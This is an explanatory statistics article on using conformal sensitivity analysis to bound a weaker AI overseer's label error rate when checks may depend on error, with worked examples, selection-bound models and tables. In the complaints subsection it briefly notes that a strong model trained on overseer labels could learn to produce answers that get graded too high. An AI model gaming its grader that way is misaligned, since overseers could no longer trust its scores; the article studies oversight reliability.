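# Conformal sensitivity analysis when the chance of checking a label depends on whether the overseer was wrong

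## Why checked labels misjudge a weaker overseer

Conformal sensitivity analysis is a family of statistical methods for putting an interval around an unseen value when the data may be a biased sample and nobody can measure the bias. It joins two older tools. Conformal prediction uses any predictor's past errors to build an interval that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Sensitivity analysis works out how far a conclusion holds up if an untestable assumption fails by a limited amount. Statisticians combined them in 2021 to estimate a treatment's effect on a single person.

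The same mathematics applies to a problem in training AI models. The labels used to train a strong model often come from a weaker overseer, such as a small model or a hurried human. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this setting at OpenAI by training models of the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. The strong models consistently outperformed their overseers. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level overseer typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the overseer and a strong model trained on correct labels. One remaining risk is that the student learns to copy its overseer's errors, so developers want to know how common those errors are, and they usually estimate this by comparing some labels with the truth. Conformal sensitivity analysis comes from causal inference, and no published study appears to have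 tested it on labels from a weaker AI overseer.

### A grader, 10,000 answers and 2,000 checks

In a made-up example with ordinary proportions, a small model grades 10,000 answers from a stronger one. People check 2,000 of the grades against the truth and find 100 wrong. We assume for now that these checks are right. The developer hopes to train on the other 8,000 grades, which stay unchecked.

The recorded features X of an item are everything logged about it before checking, including the overseer's label and stated confidence. Y is the truth. R is 1 if the item was checked and 0 if not. The check rate e(x) is the probability that an item with features x is checked. In the simplest form of the case, e(x) is 0.2 for every item.

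The case has two versions. In the first, the overseer gives a right-or-wrong label, and the developer wants to know the share of wrong labels. In the second, the overseer gives a grade from 0 to 100, which counts as wrong if it is more than 20 points from the true grade, and the developer wants an interval around each grade. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds intervals of this kind around a language model's numerical ratings, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to several judges.

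Of the 2,000 checked labels, 100 were wrong. The log therefore shows only that between 100 and 8,100 of all the labels are wrong, which is an error rate between 1 and 81 percent. Any narrower estimate requires an assumption about how the 2,000 came to be checked. That includes the obvious estimate of 5 percent, or 500 wrong labels overall.

### Split conformal prediction

For the grade version, the standard tool is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in four steps, which look like this for an overseer:

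1. Fix the predictor without using the items that will calibrate it. The "split" in the name refers to dividing the data into a part for fitting and a part for calibration. If nobody trained the overseer on the checked items, all of them can go to calibration.
2. Compute a nonconformity score S for each checked item, a number for how badly the truth fits the prediction. Here S is the distance between the overseer's grade and the true grade.
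3. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage: the wanted probability that the interval contains the truth.
4. Around each unchecked grade, draw an interval that reaches that far in both directions.

Suppose nine checks have scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 14, and the target is 80 percent. The rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 9, so a grade of 70 becomes an interval from 61 to 79.

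This works because, if the new item and the other nine are independent draws from one distribution, the new item's unknown score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. With probability 8/10 it is among the eight smallest, and then it is no larger than 9. This holds however poor the overseer is. A poor grader gets wide intervals, but they still cover at the same rate. The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the ten items would not change the probability of what one sees. The 80 percent coverage is also only an average, so it can be higher on one kind of answer and lower on another.

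With 2,000 checks and a 90 percent target, the rank is 0.9 × 2,001, rounded up to 1,801. If the score at this rank is 12, every unchecked grade gets an interval of plus or minus 12 points.

The coverage guarantee fails if the new item comes from a different population than the checked ones. Suppose that one kind of item has small errors and is more common among the checked items than in the population. The sorted list then holds too many small scores, so the cut-off is too low and the intervals are too short. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured this effect on 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wing sections, across 5,000 random splits and with a 90 percent target. Coverage averaged 90.2 percent on test items from the same population, but 82.2 percent on test items resampled to change the mix of features.

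### Repairing selection on recorded features

When the imbalance runs along features in the log, a good correction is to weight each group's error rate by its share of all the answers. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are short and half are long, and checkers check 30 percent of the short ones and 10 percent of the long ones. They find 30 errors in 1,500 short answers and 70 errors in 500 long ones. The raw error rate is still 5 percent. But the overseer errs on 2 percent of short answers and 14 percent of long ones, and since the two groups are the same size, the corrected rate for the whole set is their average, 8 percent.

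Weighting each checked item by 1/e(x) gives the overall error rate directly. A short answer counts 3⅓ times and a long one 10 times, so the 30 errors in short answers count as 100 and the 70 in long answers as 700, for a total of 800 errors in 10,000 items. For the unchecked items alone, the weight is (1 − e(x))/e(x) and the error rate is 8.75 percent. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) derives both weights for a setting where e(x) is the chance of receiving a treatment.

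Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, applies this to the sorted scores. Each score has its item's weight. The new item is added to the list with its own weight and a score of infinity, because its score is unknown. The interval's half-width is the first score at which the running total of weight reaches the fraction 1 − α of the whole. In the nine-check example, suppose the scores 7, 9 and 14 belong to long answers and the rest to short ones. The nine weights sum to 50 and a new long answer adds 10, so the running total has to reach 80 percent of 60, which is 48. It is 40 after the score of 9 and 50 after the score of 14, so the interval is plus or minus 14, not 9.

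On the wing-section data, this brought coverage back to 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with weights estimated from the features alone. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2025), in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, ran a test closer to the overseer's situation. They deleted labels from survey data on medical spending, with a probability that depended on the features. Calibrating on the remaining labels gave too little coverage, and weighting with the true probabilities brought it back to the 90 percent target.

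The repair reduces precision because a few heavily weighted items have much of the influence on the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the case of short and long answers, 2,000 weighted checks give about as much precision as 1,500 equally weighted ones. The weights also have to be right. If the developer set the check rates, the guarantee holds exactly for any number of checks. If someone has to estimate the rates afterwards, coverage can fall short, and Lei and Candès show that the shortfall is at most half the average error in the weights.

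Whether the repair works depends on why truths are missing. They are missing completely at random if checking has nothing to do with the items, as when a random draw picks the 2,000. They are missing at random if the chance of a check depends only on recorded features. Weighting covers both cases, and most newer methods are also limited to them. *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025), for instance, protects against errors in the models for the check rate and the truth, but still assumes the truths are missing at random. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) states the same condition differently, requiring that for given features, the truth have the same distribution among calibration items as among the items one wants to predict.

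### Where the repair stops

Hidden selection occurs when, among items with identical recorded features, wrong labels are checked more or less often than right ones. Statisticians then call the true labels missing not at random.

The correct weight is easy to write down even then. It is w(x, y), the factor by which a pair of features and truth is more common in the target population than among the checked items. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*, obtain it from Bayes' rule, and for checks on an overseer it reads

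w(x, y) = P(R = 1) / P(R = 1 | X = x, Y = y).

If the truth has no bearing on checking once x is known, the denominator is just e(x), and the ordinary weights are correct. If it does have a bearing, the denominator depends on y. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting keeps its coverage guarantee for any known w(x, y). They add that the result is of practical use only where someone can estimate w, and under hidden selection nobody can. The part of the weight that involves the truth is

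p(y | x) / p(y | x, R = 1) = e(x) + (1 − e(x)) · p(y | x, R = 0) / p(y | x, R = 1).

The numerator of the last fraction is the distribution of true labels among the unchecked items, and those labels are missing. More checks of the same kind would improve our estimates of everything else on the right-hand side, but not of this term.

The label version shows how much room this leaves. Each row below is a possible world, with e(x) = 0.2 for every item.

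| Share of wrong labels that get a check | Share of right labels that get a check | Wrong labels among all 10,000 | Wrong labels among the 8,000 unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.4% | 200 (2%) | 100 (1.25%) |
| 20% | 20% | 500 (5%) | 400 (5%) |
| 10% | 21.1% | 1,000 (10%) | 900 (11.25%) |
| 5% | 23.75% | 2,000 (20%) | 1,900 (23.75%) |

All four worlds produce the same log, with 100 checked labels wrong, 1,900 right and 8,000 blank, so no statistic computed from the log can tell them apart. Weighting gives every checked item a weight of 5, and the estimated error rate is 5 percent in each world. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) makes a similar point about medical records, where the assumption that recorded features explain who got the treatment cannot be tested.

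The same problem affects intervals. In the grade version, about 200 of the checked grades miss the truth by more than 12 points. If only 10 percent of such items are checked, instead of 20 percent, then about 2,000 of the 10,000 items have errors that large. The nominal 90 percent interval then covers about 80 percent of all items and 77.5 percent of the unchecked ones.

Special structure in the data can sometimes get around this. *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026) handles true values that are missing not at random by using a symmetry in data about pairs, such as links in a network. A list of graded answers has no obvious symmetry of this kind.

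### How checking comes to depend on the error

None of this takes bad faith. It follows from ordinary ways of deciding what to check.

Checking a label requires an answer key, and keys are easiest to get for easy items, such as textbook exercises or programs with tests. If questions with a key are easier than those without, in ways the log doesn't record, then errors are under-represented among the checked items and 5 percent is too low. Burns and colleagues describe an extreme form, which they call "easy-to-hard generalization", in which weak supervisors can reliably label an easy subset but not the hard examples. Logging the difficulty of each item helps only if some hard items have keys. If none do, the check rate for hard items is zero, their weight is infinite, and the only defensible interval for a hard item runs from 0 to 100.

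**Unlogged doubt.** An overseer may pass an item on for a second look because it seems doubtful. Weighting can handle this doubt if it shows up in the stated confidence, which is part of X. It can't handle doubt that goes unrecorded, as when a tired human asks a colleague about one answer and not another, or a model escalates some items but reports the same confidence on all of them. If doubt tracks error even loosely, errors are over-represented among the checked labels, and the unchecked labels are better than they look. This bias is on the safe side, but it wastes data because a rule for admitting labels to training would reject good ones. Logging the escalations doesn't solve the problem if only escalated items are checked, because every other item then has a check rate of zero.

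**Complaints.** When users' complaints trigger checks, errors are again over-represented, sometimes heavily. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose quality appeared to be 34 percent in the feedback but 83 percent after correction. If those figures are shares of good responses, a bad response was roughly nine and a half times as likely to draw feedback as a good one. An overall error rate also hides which errors go unreported. A student marked too high is unlikely to complain, so generous errors can be rare among the checks even while errors as a whole are over-represented. Generous errors are also the worse ones to train on if the strong model can learn to produce answers that get marked too high.

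**Undecided checks.** Some checks end without a verdict, and the analyst leaves them out of the count. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments about proposed US regulations, includes a hand check of its model-written labels. The annotator could decide 102 items, finding the label correct on 97, and marked two more as unsure because the comment gave no clue about who wrote it. If both of those labels were wrong, the error rate would be 7 in 104 (6.7 percent) instead of 5 in 102 (4.9 percent). The difference is small here but can be much larger when automated checkers fail. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), about 18,000 of 193,000 model outputs, or 9.7 percent, got no label because the language model meant to validate them failed to return a usable one. Whether those outputs were worse than the rest is unknown. Items that a checker can't decide are usually also hard for the overseer, and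 dropping them then makes the error rate look too low. If the 2,000 checks in the running case came from 2,200 attempts, and half of the 200 undecided labels were wrong, the error rate among the attempts would be 9.1 percent.

A real pipeline may well use answer keys, escalation and complaints at once. These bias the estimate in different directions, so the 5 percent could be right by accident.

### The same problem in causal inference and medicine

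Researchers in causal inference have studied this structure for decades under other names. A patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and doctors see only the one that follows from their choice. Jin and colleagues give the example of a drug that goes only to patients in critical condition, when nobody documented the condition. The treated patients die sooner than the whole population would if everyone took the drug. An overseer that escalates when in doubt, without logging why, has the same structure, with the check in place of the drug and the doubt in place of the critical condition.

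| Causal inference | Checks on an overseer |
|---|---|
| treated, T = 1 | checked, R = 1 |
| potential outcome under treatment, Y(1) | truth, Y |
| propensity score, e(x) | check rate, e(x) |
| unconfoundedness, or strong ignorability | truths missing at random |
| unmeasured confounder, U | unlogged signal, such as doubt |
| individual treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0) | no counterpart |

The empty cell in the last row marks a simplification. A treatment effect is the difference between two outcomes that are never observed together, and for a person outside the study, as Lei and Candès point out, both are missing. The simplest approach to that problem builds an interval for each outcome and then combines them. A graded answer has one true label, whether or not anyone checks it, so one interval is enough. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024) already work in this simpler setting in *Simultaneous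 Conformal Prediction of Missing Outcomes with Propensity Score ε-Discretization*, with observed and missing outcomes and no treatment, although they assume the outcomes are missing at random.

The analyst doesn't have to name the unlogged signal, U. Jin and colleagues note that U can always be the outcomes themselves. The analysis depends on how strongly U can shift the odds of a check, which a selection bound, written Γ, limits.

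In the evaluation of diagnostic tests, this problem is called verification bias. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, work through data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 had the invasive examination that determines whether the disease is present, and 427 of those had a positive scan. Of the 200 patients the examination showed to have the disease, 195 had a positive scan, a sensitivity of 97.5 percent. But few patients with a negative scan had the examination, so this figure leaves out most of the cases the scan missed.

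Like the weighting of short and long answers, the classic correction by Begg and Greenes assumes that verification depends only on the scan result and other recorded facts. To Duc, Chiogna and Adimari (2016) warn in *Estimation of the Volume Under the ROC Surface* that the decision to verify may depend directly on whether the patient seems to have the disease, in which case the correction no longer holds. Zhou extended it to that case by adding two numbers, one for patients with a positive test and one for those with a negative test. Each is the ratio of a diseased patient's chance of verification to a healthy patient's. Since these ratios are rarely known, the analyst supplies a range for each and gets a range for the test's accuracy.

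## Stating how far checking may depend on error

Zhou's two ratios suit a medical test that is either positive or negative, in patients who are either sick or well. A grade can be off by any number of points, and a log may hold dozens of features, so a developer would need a separate ratio for every combination. Researchers in causal inference usually replace such ratios with a single number that limits them all. This kind of reasoning goes back to a 1959 analysis of smoking and lung cancer by Cornfield and colleagues. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) recount in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* that the 1959 analysis found a genetic predisposition could explain the link only if it were nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed unlikely.

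A limit on how far checking may depend on error covers every formula that stays within it. An analyst could instead specify one exact formula for how checking depends on the truth, for instance that the odds of a check fall by a tenth with every five points of error. That gives a single corrected estimate. But Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can try every such formula, so analysts try a few and hope that similar ones would give similar results.

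### The marginal sensitivity model

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model in 2006. It concerns the odds of a check, meaning the chance that an item gets one divided by the chance that it doesn't. Let e(x, y) be the probability of a check for an item with features x and truth y. The model assumes that for every x and y,

1/Γ ≤ [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

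For someone who already knows an item's features, learning the truth can multiply or divide the odds of a check by at most Γ, the selection bound. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden selection, and the truths are missing at random. *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2018) explains Γ = 2 to mean that the real odds may be anywhere from half to double the odds based on the features alone. Some papers write Λ for the same number.

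A check rate of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. With Γ = 3, the odds can be anywhere from 0.083 to 0.75, so the check rate can be anywhere from 7.7 to 42.9 percent. In general, the lowest rate is e(x) / (e(x) + Γ(1 − e(x))) and the highest is Γe(x) / (Γe(x) + 1 − e(x)). The table gives the range for three base rates, including the 10 percent for long answers and 30 percent for short ones from the earlier example.

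| Γ | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 6.9% to 14.3% | 14.3% to 27.3% | 22.2% to 39.1% |
| 2 | 5.3% to 18.2% | 11.1% to 33.3% | 17.6% to 46.2% |
| 3 | 3.6% to 25.0% | 7.7% to 42.9% | 12.5% to 56.3% |
| 5 | 2.2% to 35.7% | 4.8% to 55.6% | 7.9% to 68.2% |

Working with odds keeps every rate between 0 and 100 percent, however large Γ is. It also makes the model symmetric between checking and not checking.

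Three of the four possible worlds behind the running case involve hidden selection. If half of the wrong labels are checked, their odds of being checked are 1 instead of 0.25, so Γ must be at least 4. If 10 percent of the wrong labels are checked, Γ must be at least 2.25, and if 5 percent are checked, it must be at least 4.75. A developer who assumes Γ = 3 therefore rules out the worlds in which 2 or 20 percent of all labels are wrong, and keeps those with 5 and 10 percent.

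Jin and colleagues state the model with an unlogged signal U in place of the truth, while Yin and colleagues use the truth itself. Tan (2022), in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, proves that a limit on the truth holds exactly when some signal that accounts for all the hidden selection obeys the same limit. The equivalence doesn't hold for every signal a developer might have in mind. Suppose that half of the 10,000 answers have no answer key and the log doesn't record which. Checkers check 40 percent of the answers with a key and none of the others, and the overseer errs on 5 percent of answers with a key and 15 percent of those without. Of the 1,000 wrong labels, 100 get a check, which is one way the 10 percent world could arise. If U is "has a key", no finite Γ is large enough, because the odds of a check without a key are zero, whereas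 Γ = 2.25 is enough if the limit is on the truth. The limit on the truth is all that is required to calculate error rates and intervals. A developer can still safely reason about a signal, because if unlogged doubt is the only source of hidden selection and moves the odds by at most a factor of 3, the truth can't move them by more than that.

### The same limit, stated for the missing truths

The model limits check rates, but the formula for the conformal weight contains the distribution of the missing truths. Bayes' rule connects the two. For items with features x,

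p(y | x, R = 1) = p(y | x) · e(x, y) / e(x)

p(y | x, R = 0) = p(y | x) · (1 − e(x, y)) / (1 − e(x)).

Dividing the expression for unchecked items by the one for checked items removes p(y | x), which nobody knows. Call the result λ(x, y):

λ(x, y) = p(y | x, R = 0) / p(y | x, R = 1) = [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] / [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))].

The right-hand side is the model's odds ratio turned upside down. A number lies between 1/Γ and Γ exactly when its reciprocal does, so the model is equivalent to

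1/Γ ≤ λ(x, y) ≤ Γ.

Under the model, among items with the same features, no true value is more than Γ times as common in the unchecked group as in the checked group, or the other way round. For a continuous grade, "common" refers to probability density. Tan says that limiting this ratio directly was part of the motivation for the model. The ratio is easy to compute for right-or-wrong labels. In the 10 percent world, 11.25 percent of the unchecked labels and 5 percent of the checked ones are wrong, so the ratio is 11.25 / 5 = 2.25, the same as the figure from the odds.

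Besides staying within the limits, λ must average 1 over the checked items at each x, because the probabilities of all possible truths among the unchecked items must add up to 1. Some truths can therefore be more common among the unchecked items than among the checked ones only if others are less common. In the 10 percent world, λ is 2.25 for wrong labels and 0.934 for right ones, and 0.05 × 2.25 + 0.95 × 0.934 = 1. Conversely, Tan explains that any λ that stays within the limits and averages 1 at every x describes a population that could have produced the data.

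### Bounds on the weight

The correct weight under hidden selection is w(x, y) = P(R = 1) / e(x, y). Since 1 / e(x, y) equals 1 + (1 − e(x, y)) / e(x, y), and the last fraction is λ(x, y) · (1 − e(x)) / e(x), the weight becomes

w(x, y) = P(R = 1) · (1 + λ(x, y) · (1 − e(x)) / e(x)).

The developer knows or can estimate everything here except λ. Putting in the smallest and largest values of λ gives

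P(R = 1) · (1 + (1 − e(x)) / (Γe(x))) ≤ w(x, y) ≤ P(R = 1) · (1 + Γ(1 − e(x)) / e(x)).

Jin et al. and Yin et al. independently derived these bounds for treatment effects, and their algorithm searches within the bounds for the least favourable weights. The bounds depend only on x, so the developer can compute them for an item without knowing its true label.

The factor P(R = 1) is the same for every item and cancels in the conformal calculation. The remaining weight is the number of items that a checked item represents, which is itself plus λ(x, y) · (1 − e(x)) / e(x) unchecked ones. At a check rate of 20 percent and Γ = 1, the weight is 1 + 4 = 5. At Γ = 3, a checked item can represent from 1⅓ to 12 unchecked ones, so the weight runs from 2⅓ to 13. At the same Γ, the weight runs from 1.8 to 8 for a short answer, where ordinary weighting would use 3⅓, and from 4 to 28 for a long one, where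 ordinary weighting would use 10. Items with low check rates have the widest ranges because most of their weight represents unchecked items. No choice of Γ helps with items whose check rate is zero.

A developer deciding whether to train on the 8,000 unchecked labels only cares about those items. The checked item then no longer represents itself, and the bounds are simpler:

[P(R = 1) / P(R = 0)] · (1 − e(x)) / (Γe(x)) ≤ w(x, y) ≤ [P(R = 1) / P(R = 0)] · Γ(1 − e(x)) / e(x).

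These bounds are the ordinary weight divided by Γ and multiplied by Γ. At Γ = 3, the upper bound is nine times the lower one at every check rate, but for the whole set of 10,000 at a 20 percent check rate, it is 5.6 times the lower one. If the target is a different batch with another mix of features, Jin and colleagues multiply both whole-set bounds by the frequency of features x in the new batch divided by their frequency in the original one. This assumes that truth and checking depend on the features in the same way as before.

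### Rosenbaum's model

The marginal model compares an item whose truth is known with the average item that has the same features. Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 model compares two possible truths. Among items with the same features, the odds of a check at truth y₁ and at truth y₂ may differ by at most a factor Γ. Rosenbaum designed the model for studies that match treated patients with similar untreated ones. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) extends it to unmatched data and gives an equivalent form that looks like a regression. In that form, the log odds of treatment are a function of x plus log Γ times a hidden score between 0 and 1, so moving the score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of treatment by Γ.

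For the same Γ, Rosenbaum's assumption is stronger than the marginal one. The overall rate e(x) is an average of the rates e(x, y), so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If the odds of any two of these rates differ by at most a factor of Γ, the odds of each also differ from those of e(x) by at most Γ. The marginal assumption does not imply Rosenbaum's. At a 20 percent check rate and Γ = 3, the marginal model allows a rate of 7.7 percent for one true label and 42.9 percent for another, and the odds of those rates differ by a factor of nine. Rosenbaum's model would allow, for example, 10 and 25 percent, whose odds differ by a factor of three. To guarantee Rosenbaum's condition with Γ = 9, one has to assume the marginal condition with Γ = 3, the square root of 9.

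A method that is valid under the marginal model is therefore also valid under Rosenbaum's with the same Γ, as Jin and colleagues note for their intervals. But its intervals are wider than necessary if the user believes Rosenbaum's stronger assumption.

The two models also require different knowledge. Saying that the odds of being checked are three times as high for wrong labels as for right ones gives a Rosenbaum ratio. The marginal ratio also depends on how common errors are, because the error rate affects the average. If errors are rare, nearly all items are correctly labelled, so the two ratios almost coincide. In the example where 10 percent of labels are wrong, the ratio is 2.25 for the marginal model and 2.41 for Rosenbaum's.

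*Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) relates the choice of model to the user's question. Rosenbaum's model does not restrict the hidden variable's distribution, so it suits the question of whether a conclusion holds whatever the hidden variable is. For a question about one specific, plausible variable, the marginal model may give tighter bounds if the distribution it implies for that variable is credible. A more practical reason to prefer the marginal model here is that Zhao and colleagues consider it the natural choice for methods that weight by the inverse of e(x), which include weighted conformal prediction.

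### Limits that differ by direction or kind of item

The lower and upper limits need not be 1/Γ and Γ. Tan replaces them with any two functions of the features, as long as the lower is at most 1 and the upper is at least 1. A developer could set both limits to 1 for kinds of answer that are checked only at random, and set the lower limit below 1 and the upper limit above 1 for kinds that are also checked because of complaints.

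People often have a view about the direction of the bias. With complaints, for example, errors may be over-represented among the checks but hardly ever under-represented. To express this, the limits on λ have to depend on the truth as well: between 1/Γ and 1 for wrong labels, and between 1 and Γ for right ones. Setting the upper limit to 1 for all labels would not work, because λ averages 1 over the checked items and would therefore have to equal 1 everywhere, which is the "missing at random" assumption. Jin and colleagues remark that their coverage result still holds for limits that depend on both x and y, although they don't develop the case. With unequal limits, it also matters which group is in the numerator of λ, and one formula in their paper prints the fraction upside down. The inversion is harmless when the limits are 1/Γ and Γ, but it would swap unequal limits.

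A developer may find it easier to think in probabilities than in odds. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, put lower and upper limits directly on the chance of seeing a value. They show that this is equivalent to splitting the items at random into three parts: one that is always observed, one that is always missing, and one where missingness may depend on the value in any way. Their main model has no features, but it can describe a group of items with the same features. With a 20 percent check rate, Γ = 3 means that 7.7 percent of items are always checked, 57.1 percent are never checked, and for the other 35.2 percent, checking may depend on the truth in any way. If that last share looks far too large for a real pipeline, Γ = 3 is probably too cautious.

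When the true values are grades, Zhao and colleagues suggest also limiting how quickly the effect on the odds may change between similar items. Without this limit, the model allows a check rate of 7.7 percent at a true grade of 70 and 42.9 percent at 71, which is hard to believe of any checking process. The limit rules out such jumps, but it requires the user to supply a second number and slows the computation.

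### Limits on the average

Γ has to hold for every item, so a single rare kind of item can determine it for all the others. Suppose that users always complain when the overseer gets one obscure topic wrong, and that 95 percent of those errors get checked, although the overall check rate for the topic is 20 percent. The odds of a check are then 19 for the errors and 0.25 for the topic overall, which differ by a factor of 76. With Γ = 76, wrong labels on any other topic with the same overall check rate could have any check rate from 0.3 to 95 percent under the model, which leaves very little to conclude.

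Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, report this criticism and illustrate it with a simulated job-training programme. Motivation, which the data do not record, strongly influences who takes part, but only among people with time to attend. As its influence grows, the Γ needed for the whole population rises to 19, far above the value that describes most participants.

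If the log identifies the obscure topic, the developer can give it its own limits. If it doesn't, some models limit the typical size of λ without limiting its extremes. Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, which measures how far λ is from 1. At each x, the average of f(λ) over the checked items must be at most ρ, and so must the average of f(1/λ) over the unchecked ones. With f(t) = t log t, this limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In one of their examples, a hidden signal follows a bell curve and adds directly to the log odds of treatment. Extreme values of the signal move the odds without limit, so no finite Γ holds, but the average of f is only about 0.2.

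This limit still has to hold at every x, but Zhang and Zhao average over the features too. They square the ratio e(x) / e(x, y), average the square over the checked items at each x and then over all x, and require the result to be at most Σ. Without hidden selection, Σ is 1.

Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, keep the limit Γ but let some items violate it. The limit has to hold for a share 1 − δ of the treated and of the untreated, and the remaining δ may have any treatment probability, including 0 or 1. For a treatment effect on an outcome with no natural maximum, even a small unrestricted share can make the ordinary average meaningless, so they estimate a differently weighted average. A label can only be right or wrong, so each unrestricted label can add at most one error. With δ = 1 percent, that is at most 80 errors among the 8,000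 unchecked labels.

Applying these definitions to the four worlds gives the smallest value of each number that would admit each world.

| Share of wrong labels that get a check | Wrong labels among all 10,000 | Γ, marginal | Γ, Rosenbaum | ρ, Kullback–Leibler | Σ, average-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4 | 4.16 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 20% | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.25 | 2.41 | 0.03 | 1.05 |
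| 5% | 20% | 4.75 | 5.92 | 0.20 | 1.47 |

The table gives some support to the critics of Γ. The worlds with 2 and 20 percent wrong labels require a similar Γ, even though the naive estimate of 5 percent is off by 3 points in the first and 15 in the second. The average measures differ clearly between the two worlds.

An average limit constrains rare items only weakly, and those items may be the errors that the developer is trying to count. In the 10 percent world, there are twice as many errors as estimated from the checks, yet Σ is only 1.05. Few people could say from experience whether 1.05 or 1.5 is a reasonable limit for their own pipeline, but most can form some opinion on whether wrong labels are a third as likely to be checked as correct ones. An average limit also doesn't cap the weight of an individual item, so the weight bounds above no longer apply and intervals need other methods.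 For labels from an overseer, Γ seems better, with separate limits for topics known to be unusual and perhaps a small δ for unusual topics that aren't known.

### The data cannot test Γ

No analysis of the log can show what Γ is, or even whether it exceeds 1, because the four worlds share one log but require values from 1 to 4.75. The data can never rule out Γ = 1, since λ = 1 everywhere fits any log, and they can't rule out large values either. In the running case, if the error rate among the unchecked labels is 0.1 percent (5 percent divided by 50), the smallest Γ that fits is 50. Zhao and colleagues prove that the data do not generally determine e(x, y). Γ is an assumption about how labels came to be checked, and it has to be justified with information from outside the log.

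The data do determine e(x), but a poor estimate of it can use up part of the allowance. If the developer fits a simple model for the check rate, Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring Γ relative to the best fit that such a model could achieve. Γ then covers the misfit as well as hidden selection. In their simulations, a logistic regression that left out a squared term got the odds wrong by a factor of up to 1.9, but a Γ of 1.1 or 1.2 was enough to bring the true mean inside the bounds because the misfit was small for most items.

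Extra assumptions about the truths themselves make the data more informative, but only modestly. Ma and colleagues consider values that follow a normal distribution with a known spread. Some values are missing at random and others for reasons that depend on the value, in unknown shares. The shortest reliable confidence interval for the mean then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log n), where n is the number of items. Going from 10,000 items to 10 million would shorten it by about a quarter, while an ordinary confidence interval would become about 30 times shorter. If the spread is also unknown, the interval stops shrinking as n grows.

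## Bounding the error rate of right-or-wrong labels

When a label can only be right or wrong, an interval around each item is not very informative. With 5 percent errors and a 90 percent target, answering "right" for every item already meets the target. The developer needs to know what share of the 8,000 unchecked labels is wrong. For a given Γ, simple arithmetic bounds that share.

### From the selection bound to an error rate

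Let m be the error rate among checked labels with features x, and u the unknown error rate among unchecked labels with the same features. The ratio λ from the marginal sensitivity model then has two values, u/m for wrong labels and (1 − u)/(1 − m) for right ones, and both must lie between 1/Γ and Γ. The first condition gives m/Γ ≤ u ≤ Γm. The second gives 1 − Γ(1 − m) ≤ u ≤ 1 − (1 − m)/Γ. Since both must hold,

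max(m/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − m)) ≤ u ≤ min(Γm, 1 − (1 − m)/Γ).

For a fairly accurate overseer, only the limits m/Γ and Γm matter. The other upper limit is tighter when m exceeds 1/(Γ + 1), which is 25 percent at Γ = 3. Suppose Γ = 3 and the overseer is wrong on 30 percent of the checked labels. Then Γm gives an upper limit of 90 percent on the error rate among the unchecked labels. But right labels make up 70 percent of the checked labels, so they must make up at least a third of that, 23.3 percent, of the unchecked ones, and the error rate there is at most 76.7 percent.

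In the running case, m is 5 percent, and Γ = 3 allows an error rate of up to 15 percent among the unchecked labels, or 1,200 wrong labels. Adding the 100 that the checkers found gives at most 1,300, which is 13 percent of all 10,000 labels.

| Γ | Wrong among the 8,000 unchecked | Wrong among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3.3% to 7.5% | 3.7% to 7% |
| 2 | 2.5% to 10% | 3% to 9% |
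| 3 | 1.7% to 15% | 2.3% to 13% |
| 5 | 1% to 25% | 1.8% to 21% |
| 10 | 0.5% to 50% | 1.4% to 41% |
| no limit | 0% to 100% | 1% to 81% |

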